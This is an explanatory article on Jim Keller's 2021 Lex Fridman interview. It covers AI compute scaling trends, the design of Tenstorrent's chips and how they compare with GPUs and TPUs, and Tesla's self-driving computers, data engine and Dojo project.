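# Jim Keller's second interview with Lex Fridman (2021): AI chips, Tesla and machine intelligence

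## Who Jim Keller is, and why he expected computing power to keep growing

Jim Keller is an American engineer who designs microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. On 18 February 2021, the AI researcher Lex Fridman released his second interview with Keller as episode 162 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. It lasted about two and three-quarter hours. The chapter list on the podcast's website starts with processor design and Moore's law, moves on to AI chips and Tesla's self-driving hardware, and ends with aliens, love and regrets.

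By the time of the 2021 interview, Keller had worked on processors for almost forty years. He joined Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading computer maker of the time, in 1982 and stayed until 1998, working on its VAX and Alpha machines. At AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, he was lead architect of the K8 chip and co-wrote the specification for x86-64, the instruction set that most PCs and servers still use. He went to Apple in 2008, where he worked on the A4 and A5 chips for early iPhones and iPads, and was back at AMD from 2012 to 2015 to work on the Zen processors. From January 2016 he ran hardware engineering for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He then spent two years at Intel, until June 2020. In December 2020 he became president and chief technology officer of Tenstorrent, a start-up that makes AI chips, and he has been its chief executive since January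 2023.

He told Fridman that he had also been the first investor in Tenstorrent, which a friend had founded. The company sold AI hardware, so he had a financial interest in the growing demand he predicted. He is a chip architect, not an AI researcher, which makes him a stronger authority on what computers can do and what they cost than on what neural networks will learn.

### Neural networks and the chips that run them

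A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions today. Training sets these numbers automatically. A computer runs the network on example data, measures the error in its output, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Inference means running a trained network on new input, as when a chatbot answers a question.

Most of the arithmetic in both is matrix multiplication, which multiplies two tables of numbers to produce a third. To fill one cell of the result, the computer multiplies a row of the first table by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the products. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope described the whole operation as three nested loops with one multiplication and one addition at every step. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion steps. None of the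 million cells in the result depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can fill many at once.

That is why AI runs largely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to run many small programs at once, originally to work out the colour of each point in an image. GPUs also suit AI because models do a lot of arithmetic for every number they fetch from memory, and a GPU has plenty of arithmetic units, according to the lecture slides for Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing.

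### Keller's account of growth

Moore's law, strictly, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Fridman used the term more loosely to mean exponential growth in computing capability. He mentioned that OpenAI had recently found that better algorithms alone were improving training efficiency faster than Moore's law, and he asked Keller whether future gains would come from hardware, software or both. Keller answered that the graph combined about half a dozen trends, and he discussed some of them separately.

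Keller expected chips to keep doubling in performance every two years. This was the slowest source of growth he described, though Fridman pointed out that only a chip designer would call that rate slow. Keller said the efficiency of neural networks had also "improved dramatically", because the first inventions in the field left so much room for refinement. He traced steady gains from AlexNet and ResNet, two image-recognition networks of the 2010s, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had also put more computers on a single problem, going from one computer to several, then to several GPUs, then to arrays of thousands. Keller called this "an independent vector", since it does not rely on any chip getting better, and he thought it "probably the richest thing" of all as a source of future growth.

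As more computers are added to a system, each one tends to do less useful work. They wait for one another and send data back and forth, and software that suited a small system breaks on a large one. Keller gave the example of Google's search engine, which began on something like a laptop. As Google spread it over more machines, the company kept hitting new bottlenecks and had to redesign the software each time. Keller said that a scheduler that hands out work across a thousand computers seems insane for one search but makes perfect sense for a million.

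Hence his line "The future of computing is inefficiency, not efficiency." His own figures show what he meant. Suppose that a network works well on 100 computers, and that the version which can spread over 10,000 runs ten times slower on each. (Keller did not say whether "network" meant the neural network or the links between the machines; the sum is the same.) Count the work of one computer in the small system as 1:

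- 100 computers × 1 = 100
- 10,000 computers × 0.1 = 1,000

If a system has a hundred times as many computers but wastes nine-tenths of each one's capacity, it does ten times as much work, but each unit of work costs ten times more. Keller accepted this and said scaling would continue "as long as there's dollar value there". He said Google and Facebook had shown that there was.

Keller gave a small-scale example from Tesla. To measure the current coming out of a car's battery, engineers could use either a resistor or a small computer with a sensor. Tesla chose the computer because it was cheaper. It was also faster than the computer Keller had worked on in 1982. Almost all of its power would presumably go unused, but at that price the waste didn't matter. Keller concluded that computers would end up in everything, including the toy hedgehog on Fridman's table.

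He saw no shortage of material either. A large chip is about an inch square and 40 microns thick, he said, so 10,000 of them would fit in a shoebox, though somebody would have to work out how to cool and power them.

### Growth since the interview

The research group Epoch AI has measured much of what Keller described. It took the models with the most training computation from 2018 on and fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. Training computation is the product of these three factors, so the shares in the last column are on a logarithmic scale.

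| Source of growth | Increase per year | Time to double | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 16 months | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 20 months | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 24 months | about 27% |

The bottom row almost exactly matches Keller's doubling every two years. He was also right that the number of chips grew faster than their speed. At these rates over five years, a chip becomes between five and six times faster and the number of chips grows about fourteenfold, a narrower gap than his "snail's pace" exchange with Fridman might suggest. He left out the middle row, which shows that developers also got more computation by running the machines for longer.

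That source may be nearly exhausted. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve during the run and a competitor who starts later can overtake it. On current trends, it estimates, the largest language models will reach that limit around 2027. Developers who want to keep up the pace would then need more chips, the approach Keller favoured.

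Companies have since built much larger arrays than the thousands of GPUs Keller spoke of in 2021. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip now used as a common unit, and by June 2025 the record was 300,000. Epoch AI later put a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at roughly 700,000, with a power supply of about 1.1 gigawatts, or some 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, Keller's shoebox of 10,000 chips would need around 16 megawatts, so cooling and power, which he mentioned only in an aside, were the hard part of the problem.

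The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Those figures combine more chips with better ones. If chips still improve at 1.41× a year, the increase in their number accounts for a factor of about 1.8, so it still contributes more than better chips do, consistent with Keller's ranking. The same was true in the third quarter of 2026 at Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips. It shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful.

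Keller's condition that the result be worth the money is harder to settle. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building a data centre that draws one gigawatt at about $38 billion. Keller's examples, Google and Facebook, ran businesses in which scale had already proved profitable. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Spending at that level is partly a bet on future income. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. But strong demand at today's prices does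 not guarantee that those prices will repay the investment.

### Cheaper answers and wasteful machines

The efficiency of neural networks, which Keller mentioned only briefly, has improved faster than anything else in his account. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

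Better hardware explains little of this decline. Roodman and Bye estimate that it is six times as fast as the decline in the price of computing power in general. Since these are exponential rates, computing power gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a further factor of eight or nine to explain. Some of that clearly comes from better models. Epoch AI reports that to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

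Some of the decline is probably due to pricing. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, in which case investors are paying for part of the decline. The estimates also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the same question, cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Even the lowest of these figures is about twice the rate for computing power.

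A 13-fold annual fall in cost is compatible with the future of "inefficiency" that Keller described. Roodman and Bye measure the cost of an answer of fixed quality. Keller was talking about the work that each computer does as the system around it grows, and in the same conversation he said that networks were becoming more efficient. Cheaper answers also give people a reason to use more computers. A company that quadruples its spending while the price falls 13-fold could buy 52 times as many answers of last year's quality, but in practice developers put much of the money into larger and more capable models.

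Engineers seem to have avoided most of the waste in Keller's example so far, and the growth he expected has come without the tenfold loss per machine that he was willing to accept. If scale wasted that much, the share of each chip's peak speed used in training should have fallen as the number of chips rose. Epoch AI found that it rose slightly, by about 1.1× a year, although from only 22 models. Inference has also become more efficient. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared the capacity to run AI agents with the raw arithmetic speed of the chips sold. Raw speed grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so each unit of it delivered almost 1.8 times as much capacity.

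## How Tenstorrent's chips were meant to differ from GPUs

Most of the growth in AI computing since 2021 has been on GPUs, which were originally designed to draw pictures. Tenstorrent's founders bet that a chip designed around neural networks could run them better. Keller explained the bet to Fridman by asking where a computer's parallelism, its ability to do many things at once, comes from.

### Found and given parallelism

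On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Keller described most programs as a "linear narrative". The programmer writes one step after another, and the processor has to find which steps it can start early. Keller calls this found parallelism. For example, a C program might fetch a number, test it and do one of two things depending on the result. The number may be in main memory, a couple of hundred clock cycles away. A modern processor doesn't wait for it, but predicts which way the test will go and which data the program will need next. It copies that data into a small cache only a couple of cycles away and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and goes back.

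Given parallelism needs no prediction because the work is already divided. Keller's example was an image of 8 million pixels. A GPU runs a small program, called a shader, on each pixel to work out its colour from factors such as the surface and the angle of the light, without waiting for the results of neighbouring pixels. Keller said in *An AnandTech Interview with Jim Keller* (Cutress, 2021) that a large GPU could run about 6,000 of these programs at once, so each thread runs a thousand or more per frame. A chip built for this kind of work can do arithmetic in the space that a conventional processor gives to predictors.

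Neural networks have plenty of given parallelism, since every cell in a matrix multiply is independent of the others. But a network is a long series of such operations, and each one needs the results of earlier ones. Together they form a computation graph, in which data flows from one operation to the next. Keller said that pixels "don't talk to each other", whereas the parts of a neural network do. In February 2021 he told Fridman that he was still deciding how fundamental this difference was. By June he told Cutress that there were "genuinely three different kinds of computers: CPUs, GPUs, and AI", with Nvidia somewhere between the second and the third.

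The graph matters to a chip designer because moving data takes time and energy. If a chip writes every result to memory and reads it back for the next operation, it can spend longer moving data than doing arithmetic. Keller preferred to leave data spread over many processors and send each result straight to the processor that needs it next. The size of those processors is a compromise. A GPU thread is very small for a big matrix multiply, but one multiplier covering the whole chip would waste power moving numbers across it. Tenstorrent chose about 100 medium-sized cores per chip, each capable of roughly four trillion operations a second.

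### From PyTorch to packets

Keller described how Tenstorrent's hardware runs a neural network written in PyTorch, the Python library researchers usually use. PyTorch turns the code into a graph. Tenstorrent's compiler then cuts each large matrix multiply into pieces sized for one core, assigns each piece to a core, and lays out the data. It also produces intermediate versions of the program, which engineers can simulate to see how the work will move through the machine. At the lowest level, it schedules kernels, small routines that do the arithmetic, rearrange data or move it.

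Cores send results to one another as packets. When a packet arrives, the core does some work on it and may then send packets to other cores. If the destination is on another chip, the hardware adds an Ethernet header, sends the packet down the cable and removes the header at the other end. Tenstorrent's second production chip had 16 Ethernet ports for this purpose, and the same compiler was supposed to spread one graph over as many chips as the customer had connected.

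The company has kept this basic core, which it calls Tensix, through three generations of chip: Grayskull, Wormhole and Blackhole. *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026) describes the latest, Blackhole, which has 120 cores in a grid. Each core has 1.5 megabytes of memory, a unit that multiplies matrices, a slower unit for other arithmetic, and five tiny processors that do none of a model's arithmetic. One of the five usually brings data in, three feed the arithmetic units and collect their output, and the last sends results on. The next block of numbers therefore arrives while the units are still working on the current one. Each matrix unit does 2,048 multiplications and 2,048 additions per clock cycle.

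Keller wanted reasonable PyTorch code to run fast without tweaking. A customer who plugged in a card and downloaded the driver should have a network running in about an hour. He also wanted the same architecture to work from 100 milliwatts to a megawatt.

He thought GPUs failed the first of these tests. A large matrix multiply written naively for a GPU will run at 5 to 10% of the chip's peak speed, he said. To do better, the programmer has to rearrange one of the matrices so that the chip reads it in order, cut both into blocks that suit the chip's groups of threads, and time the instructions so they don't compete for the same registers. People who can do this are known as "CUDA ninjas", after CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

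Suppose a GPU has a peak of 100 trillion operations a second and has to multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each cell of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions:

- Total work: 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 137 billion operations
- Time at peak speed: about 1.4 milliseconds
- Time at 5 to 10% of peak: about 14 to 27 milliseconds

On Keller's figures, then, a customer without a ninja would need ten or twenty GPUs to do the work of one.

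### The objection from Tensor Cores

Keller also said that GPUs "emulate" matrix operations with large groups of small programs. This was already out of date for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Since the V100 in 2017, these have had dedicated matrix units, called Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of two matrices in one operation. Tenstorrent's chips were still months from sale at the time of the interview.

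His point about programming holds up better. Tensor Cores do the arithmetic, but programmers still have to get the right data to them in time, and the layout of that data matters as much as before. Most people never notice, because PyTorch passes ordinary matrix multiplies to a library that experts have already tuned. Keller called such libraries "a good strategy for some things". New operations that no library covers are still hard to program.

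GPUs are not the only chips that are hard to program, though. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Nvidia and AMD GPUs with five rivals, including Google's TPU and chips from Cerebras and Groq but nothing from Tenstorrent. They named programmability as a main bottleneck, because compiling a program could take up to 5,000 times as long on the newer designs as on a GPU. Keller had hoped the newer designs would be easier to program, but years of other people's work on CUDA had made GPUs more convenient despite their awkward design.

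### Peak speed and real speed

Fridman cited a figure of 368 trillion operations a second for Grayskull, apparently better than Nvidia's T4 inference GPU, and asked what such numbers meant in practice. Keller replied that the first question was whether the hardware could run a program more or less as its author had written it.

Keller had good reason to change the subject, because a peak figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every cycle and depends heavily on the number format. *Attention in SRAM on Tenstorrent Grayskull* (2024) gives the peak of the Grayskull e150 card as 332 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers but only 92 trillion for 16-bit ones. Fridman's figure was presumably also for 8-bit numbers.

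Pizzini Cavagna, Cesarini and Bartolini (2025) made the first independent comparison of Tenstorrent and Nvidia chips on matrix multiplication, in *Assessing Tenstorrent's RISC-V MatMul Acceleration Capabilities*. They used the e75, the smallest Grayskull card, which has a 16-bit peak of 55 trillion operations a second. With Tenstorrent's standard routine, and the data already on the card, it multiplied two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in 4.8 milliseconds, or about 29 trillion operations a second. That is roughly half the card's peak, and far above the 5 to 10% that Keller gave for naive GPU code. But the routine came from a library, so the fair comparison is with GPU library code. Nvidia's V100 and A100, running PyTorch's matrix multiply, were faster at every matrix size tested.

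Tuning mattered on Grayskull too. The best result, 79% of peak, needed a special kernel and a matrix spread by hand over the cores' local memories. The matrix was 2,048 by 2,048, the largest size tested that would fit in those memories. Grayskull did better on energy efficiency. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues measured up to 1.55 trillion operations a second per watt, more than the A100 at reduced precision but less at the highest precision.

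For language models, memory often matters more than arithmetic. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per weight takes up about 8 gigabytes, and Blackhole's memory delivers 512 gigabytes a second, so a single chip cannot produce much more than 60 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units could in principle keep up with tens of thousands. Moritz and Dong measured 44 with their own software, and ran the same code on Google's TPU v6e, which has 3.2 times the memory bandwidth:

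| Model | Blackhole, one request | TPU v6e, one request | Blackhole, 16 requests | TPU v6e, 16 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 131 | 408 | 1,270 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 120 | 206 | 1,178 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 74 | 252 | 806 |

*(Total tokens per second, one chip of each kind.)*

With one request, the TPU was 2.8 to 3.2 times faster, about what the difference in memory bandwidth would predict, so Tenstorrent's architecture neither helped nor hurt much. With sixteen requests, the gap stayed near threefold for two of the models but grew to almost sixfold for Qwen3.5-9B, so something other than bandwidth was limiting Blackhole on that model. Price could offset some of Blackhole's disadvantage for a buyer, since it uses GDDR6, which is cheaper than the TPU's memory.

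A matrix unit that works on large blocks also has a drawback that Keller didn't mention. Blackhole usually stores numbers in tiles of 32 by 32. When it generates text for one user, it often has only one row to process, so 31 of the 32 rows in each tile are padding. Much of the work in *Libtt* is on kernels that skip the empty rows.

Keller told Fridman that the hardware was "built to scale naturally", but warned that scaling is "a mountain to climb". Moritz and Dong found that Qwen3-8B ran 2.65 times as fast on four Blackhole chips as on one. The chips split the work of reading the weights, but other parts of each step, such as choosing the next token, don't get faster. The larger Qwen3-14B, which spends more of its time reading weights, ran 3.1 times as fast on four chips as on one.

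Several groups have also tested Wormhole on scientific simulations, which Tenstorrent didn't design it for. One Wormhole die was 4.3 times slower than Nvidia's H100 at solving a system of equations with 16-bit numbers, and 8.8 times slower with 32-bit ones, according to *Numerical Kernels on a Spatial Accelerator* (2026), though the H100 is a newer chip with much faster memory. In *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator* (2026), Wormhole was 1.5 to 2.2 times faster than a 24-core Intel processor on a large problem but much slower on a small one. Its advantage is again in energy use. In *Accelerating Gravitational N-Body Simulations Using the RISC-V-Based Tenstorrent Wormhole* (2025), an astrophysics simulation used 1.8 times less energy on four Wormhole cards than on ordinary processors. In most of these tests, Wormhole used lower-precision numbers than the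 chips it was compared with, which makes its results look better.

The milliwatt end of Keller's range remains untested. The card in *Stencil Computations on Tenstorrent Wormhole* (2026) drew about 11 watts when idle, more than a hundred times his lower limit. Tenstorrent licenses its cores to other chipmakers, who could build something much smaller. At the upper end, Ward-Foxton reported in *Jim Keller: 'AI Still Obeys the Old Laws of Compute'* (2026) that the company has shown 512 Blackhole chips running DeepSeek-671B, a very large language model, at up to 350 tokens a second for each of 32 users, or about 22 tokens a second per chip. The system responds very quickly to each user but uses a great deal of hardware to do it.

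### What became of the compiler

Keller knew that other AI chips had failed because of their software. In AnandTech's *An Interview with Tenstorrent*, he recalled advising the company's founder, Ljubisa Bajic, to make sure he always had software to run on whatever he built. Other companies had made their chips first and then discovered that they were terrible to program.

Tenstorrent had a graph compiler from early on, and later sold it as TT-Buda to customers who wanted to get models running "with ease". But users sometimes had to change settings by hand, and Tenstorrent's *Advanced User Guide* lists these settings, including one to try when the compiler could find no valid way to fit an operation onto the cores. By July 2025 its documentation marked TT-Buda as deprecated, and Tenstorrent archived it in February 2026. The replacement, TT-Forge, uses MLIR, the engineer Chris Lattner's framework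 for building compilers. Keller had praised MLIR in the interview and said that Tenstorrent had started its own software before MLIR was ready. Tenstorrent has since deprecated TT-Torch, one of the new stack's front ends for PyTorch, and its *TT-Forge* page now directs users to another, TT-XLA.

Moritz and Dong ran the test suite of JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, on a copy of TT-XLA that was almost three months old. About 30% of the tests that ran failed, and TT-XLA crashed on start-up with a newer version of JAX. For a model that Tenstorrent does not already support, the documented route was to rewrite it by hand, choosing the data layout, the place in memory and the arrangement of cores, which would probably take more than an hour. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly describes software maturity as Tenstorrent's "binding constraint".

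Yet Moritz and Dong also produced the best evidence that Keller's first aim was achievable. Their own software, libtt, failed only about 6% of the same JAX tests. It runs one existing PyTorch program for serving language models without changes to the program's source, and it also trains models. On a single chip serving one user, it generated 46 tokens a second with Qwen3-8B, against 39 for Tenstorrent's hand-written version, and 43 against 22 with Qwen3.5-9B. The number formats differ slightly, so the comparison is rough. libtt required nearly 400 patches to Tenstorrent's code and many hand-written kernels. It still needs expert programmers, but they work on the compiler, where one person's effort can serve every customer.

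The graph has become less central than Keller suggested. TT-Buda could place several operations on different parts of the chip at the same time, which fits his description of packets flowing from core to core. In the software that Moritz and Dong describe, each operation is usually a separate program. The chip runs these programs in sequence, much as a GPU does, and intermediate results go to memory and back unless the compiler has fused neighbouring operations into one. Fusion recovers part of the original idea, and researchers are still extending it, for example in *Operator Fusion for LLM Inference on the Tensix Architecture* (2026).

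### Keller's "Sure" about Nvidia

Fridman asked whether hardware centred on graphs and deep learning, such as Google's TPU, could overtake Nvidia's. Keller said "Sure," agreeing that it was possible without predicting whether or when it would happen.

Keller compared neural networks with rasterization, which means finding the pixels a triangle covers. He had once written a slow, ugly program for it. A dedicated circuit is simpler and much faster, and he expected the same to be true for matrix multiplication and for moving data between multiplications. The weakness in this argument is that Nvidia can build specialized circuits too, and had begun to with Tensor Cores. When Fridman asked if Nvidia would be unable to change direction, Keller answered "We'll see" and added that big companies do occasionally manage it.

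Tenstorrent remains far smaller than Nvidia. By December 2024 it had signed contracts worth nearly $150 million in total, according to Fortune (2024), while Nvidia's data-centre business was taking in tens of billions of dollars a quarter, or more than $150 million a day. Customers have kept using Nvidia's CUDA software. Keller attributes its hold on the market to accumulation rather than quality and has called it "a swamp, not a moat", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller criticizes Nvidia's CUDA, x86*.

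Investors still think the company has a chance. On 19 October 2026, Tenstorrent (2026) announced that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion to pay for volume manufacturing and expansion abroad. Its previous round, in December 2024, valued it at about $2.6 billion. Since the new valuation includes the cash raised, investors valued the existing business at $4.7 billion. According to Sacra, Qualcomm was reportedly discussing a takeover in June at a much higher price, $8 billion to $10 billion. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B* that Tenstorrent's named customers include the trading firm Virtu Financial, which also invested in the round.

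Google's TPU, which Fridman mentioned in his question, is a more serious test of Keller's answer. It has large matrix units and relies on a compiler to schedule a network's operations in advance. Google can also fill it with its own work without winning customers from CUDA. Shipments of Google's chips were growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, and Google was a much stronger backer of the idea behind Keller's "Sure" than Tenstorrent was. Every challenger still measured itself against Nvidia.

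## Tesla's self-driving computer and software trained on data

Before joining Tenstorrent, Keller led the team at Tesla that designed a computer for the company's cars to run its own neural networks. He told Fridman that Tesla's hardware and software engineers worked closely together on one body of software, whereas a company that sells general-purpose AI chips has to satisfy many customers with different needs.

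### What a self-driving computer should cost

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Keller compared three approaches. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, started with chips of about 40 square millimetres. Its product had to be inexpensive because carmakers pay little for parts. Keller said a navigation system that sells for $1,500 might contain $25 worth of parts. Mobileye added features as they became affordable. Its early software found traffic lights and lane lines with conventional image processing.

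Nvidia repurposed its GPUs for self-driving. Keller described a platform that cost about $3,000, drew 1,000 watts or more, and had two chips of 800 square millimetres, two of 200 and a lot of expensive memory. Together, the four chips had 50 times as much silicon as one of Mobileye's. He thought the same approach had influenced Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and start-ups that put a 5,000-watt server in the boot. They reasoned that $10,000 was an acceptable price for a computer that replaced a paid driver.

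Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted a computer cheap enough to put in every Tesla, whether or not the owner ever used self-driving. Tesla introduced that computer, Hardware 3, in 2019. Keller told Cutress that the project went from nothing to driving a car in 18 months, and that Tesla had built a million of them in the previous year. He probably meant chips, since Tesla made about half a million cars in 2020 and each computer contains two. Computers costing $10,000 each would have added about $5 billion to the cost of those cars.

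### Whether Hardware 3 was enough

Keller had wondered whether Hardware 3 was too slow by a factor of two, five, ten or a hundred. He told Fridman he had thought it "probably wasn't enough", but that Tesla was "doing pretty well with it now". He liked the videos of test versions handling complicated junctions, though the driver still had to intervene about once per drive. A year earlier he had sounded more confident about self-driving in general. Electrek quoted him as saying that progress "disappoints in the short run, surprises in the long run."

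His original doubt was correct. In January 2025 Musk conceded on an earnings call that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most advanced driver-assistance package. In April 2026 he said that Hardware 3 could not run unsupervised FSD, which needs no human to watch the road. He blamed its memory bandwidth, which is 48 gigabytes a second compared with 384 for its successor, Hardware 4, according to 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了* (2026).

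As with the language models on Blackhole, bandwidth limits how large a network the car can use. If the computer reads every weight for each of 30 sets of camera images a second, at one byte per weight, the limits are:

- Hardware 3: 48 ÷ 30 = 1.6 gigabytes, or at most 1.6 billion weights
- Hardware 4: 384 ÷ 30 = 12.8 gigabytes, or at most 12.8 billion weights

Musk later blamed a controller fault for part of the gap. Without the fault, Hardware 3 would have had a third of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth instead of an eighth, as Schock (2026) reported in *Tesla HW3* from Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. The eightfold shortfall is within the range Keller had considered, although he was asking about computing power, not memory.

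About 4 million cars have Hardware 3, and some of their owners paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for FSD (快科技, *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD*, 2026). In April, Musk proposed small factories that would fit new computers and cameras. By October Tesla had no schedule for this, and on its earnings call it skipped a shareholder's question about free upgrades while answering lower-ranked ones (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). At the December meeting, an owner asked for a discount on a new car and the right to transfer FSD to it. Musk said yes but gave no terms. Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March (Hale, *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, 2026).

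The retrofit is technically possible. Sina Auto reported that independent engineers had put a Hardware 4 computer into a 2022 Model 3, using adapters for the old cables but replacing every camera. One analyst estimated that Tesla might charge $3,000 to $5,000 per car. For all 4 million cars, the total would be $12 billion to $20 billion, though Tesla's promise covered only customers who had bought FSD. Putting a cheap computer in every car made sense, but selling self-driving on it before anyone knew how much computing the task needed was an expensive mistake.

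### Software 2.0 and the data engine

The computing requirement was hard to predict because Tesla was changing how it made the software. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, had described this kind of change in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction. In Software 2.0, the programmer chooses a goal, such as matching a set of examples, and a rough structure for the network. Training then searches for weights that meet the goal, and those weights are the program. Karpathy acknowledged that people might have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

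Keller agreed with Karpathy that the future of software was programs made from data. He said Tesla's system had begun with a lot of hand-written image processing, and Karpathy had been "basically eliminating it" by moving everything into the network.

A programmer can fix a bug by editing a line of code, but nobody knows which of a network's millions of weights to edit. Engineers have to change the examples instead. Fridman called the procedure the "data engine", a term he attributed to Karpathy. At a Tesla event in 2019, Karpathy illustrated it with a bicycle on a rack at the back of a car:

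1. The network reports two objects, a car and a bicycle, where the driving software needs only one.
2. Engineers ask Tesla's cars to send in more images of bicycles attached to cars.
3. People label each image with the right answer, a single car.
4. Engineers retrain the network on the larger set of examples.
5. Tesla sends the new network to its cars, and drivers run into the next failure.

Keller saw labelling as the bottleneck. If a person needs one minute per image, a million images take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, didn't need hand labelling because it learned by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Cars could also supply data that needs no hand labelling, since millions of people drive successfully every day. Fridman gave the example of pairing what a car's cameras see with what the driver did one second later,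 so that the driver's action serves as the label.

Fridman doubted that this would be enough to solve all of driving. Keller replied that comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance devices, was already trying it. A weakness of the method is that good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

Keller thought a network trained on unlimited data might be far too big for a car. He proposed first building a network of whatever size solved the problem, then shrinking it to something Tesla could afford to ship. He didn't say how to shrink it, but one common method is distillation, in which engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Another is to store each weight with fewer bits.

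Tesla went much further in this direction with version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024. It replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with one neural network that takes in camera images and controls the car, trained end to end on millions of video clips. This fits Keller's forecast, although Tesla publishes too little about its training for outsiders to know how much labelling remains.

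The reduction step worked less well. Since June 2026 Tesla has sent Hardware 3 cars a cut-down network, FSD V14 Lite, but drivers still have to supervise it, as they do the full network in Hardware 4 cars. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now expects to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, and only in the areas where its own taxis operate.

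### Pictures without triangles

Keller also expected trained networks to replace hand-written graphics code. He said networks could already produce realistic pictures without triangles, shaders or light maps, so "the future of graphics is probably AI". A user would ask for a cat, then ask to make it a tabby, a little smaller or shorter-haired. The user would need to send very little data because the network has already learned what cats look like.

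Part of this has happened. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a text description and redraws it as the user moves around, though the world stays consistent for only a few minutes. Games still begin with triangles, but Nvidia's DLSS 4 can generate up to three frames for each conventionally rendered one. *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in FSD V15, which Tesla began sending to North American cars in November 2026, the driving model itself draws the live view of the car's surroundings.

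### Dojo

Training on huge amounts of video needs a lot of computing, so Tesla started the Dojo project to build its own machine for it. Keller was there at the beginning and recalled that the engineers asked what they would build for very large training problems if they had no constraints. They worried about cooling a 10,000-watt board until they spoke to people at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, who considered that a small amount of power. Fridman said that Musk wanted to go ahead only if Dojo was far better than racks of GPUs. Keller was glad that Tesla was trying, but he said he couldn't tell how it would turn out and that the project had changed direction several times since he left.

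Tesla presented the design in August 2021. Each unit held 25 chips of about 400 watts each, which matches the 10,000 watts Keller remembered. But Tesla kept buying GPUs, and by the end of 2024 it had a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s in Texas. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Musk had disbanded the Dojo team and that its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving. Musk called the second generation of Dojo "an evolutionary dead end", because Tesla's planned in-car chips could also do training. In January 2026 he said that work on a third generation would resume.

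The in-car chips have therefore lasted better than Dojo, the training machine. According to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), Tesla plans to start volume production of the next in-car chip, AI5, in the second quarter of 2027, with about ten times the computing power of Hardware 4. Dojo also served only one customer, so the close teamwork Keller valued was not enough to make it better than Nvidia's GPUs.

### How people learn to drive

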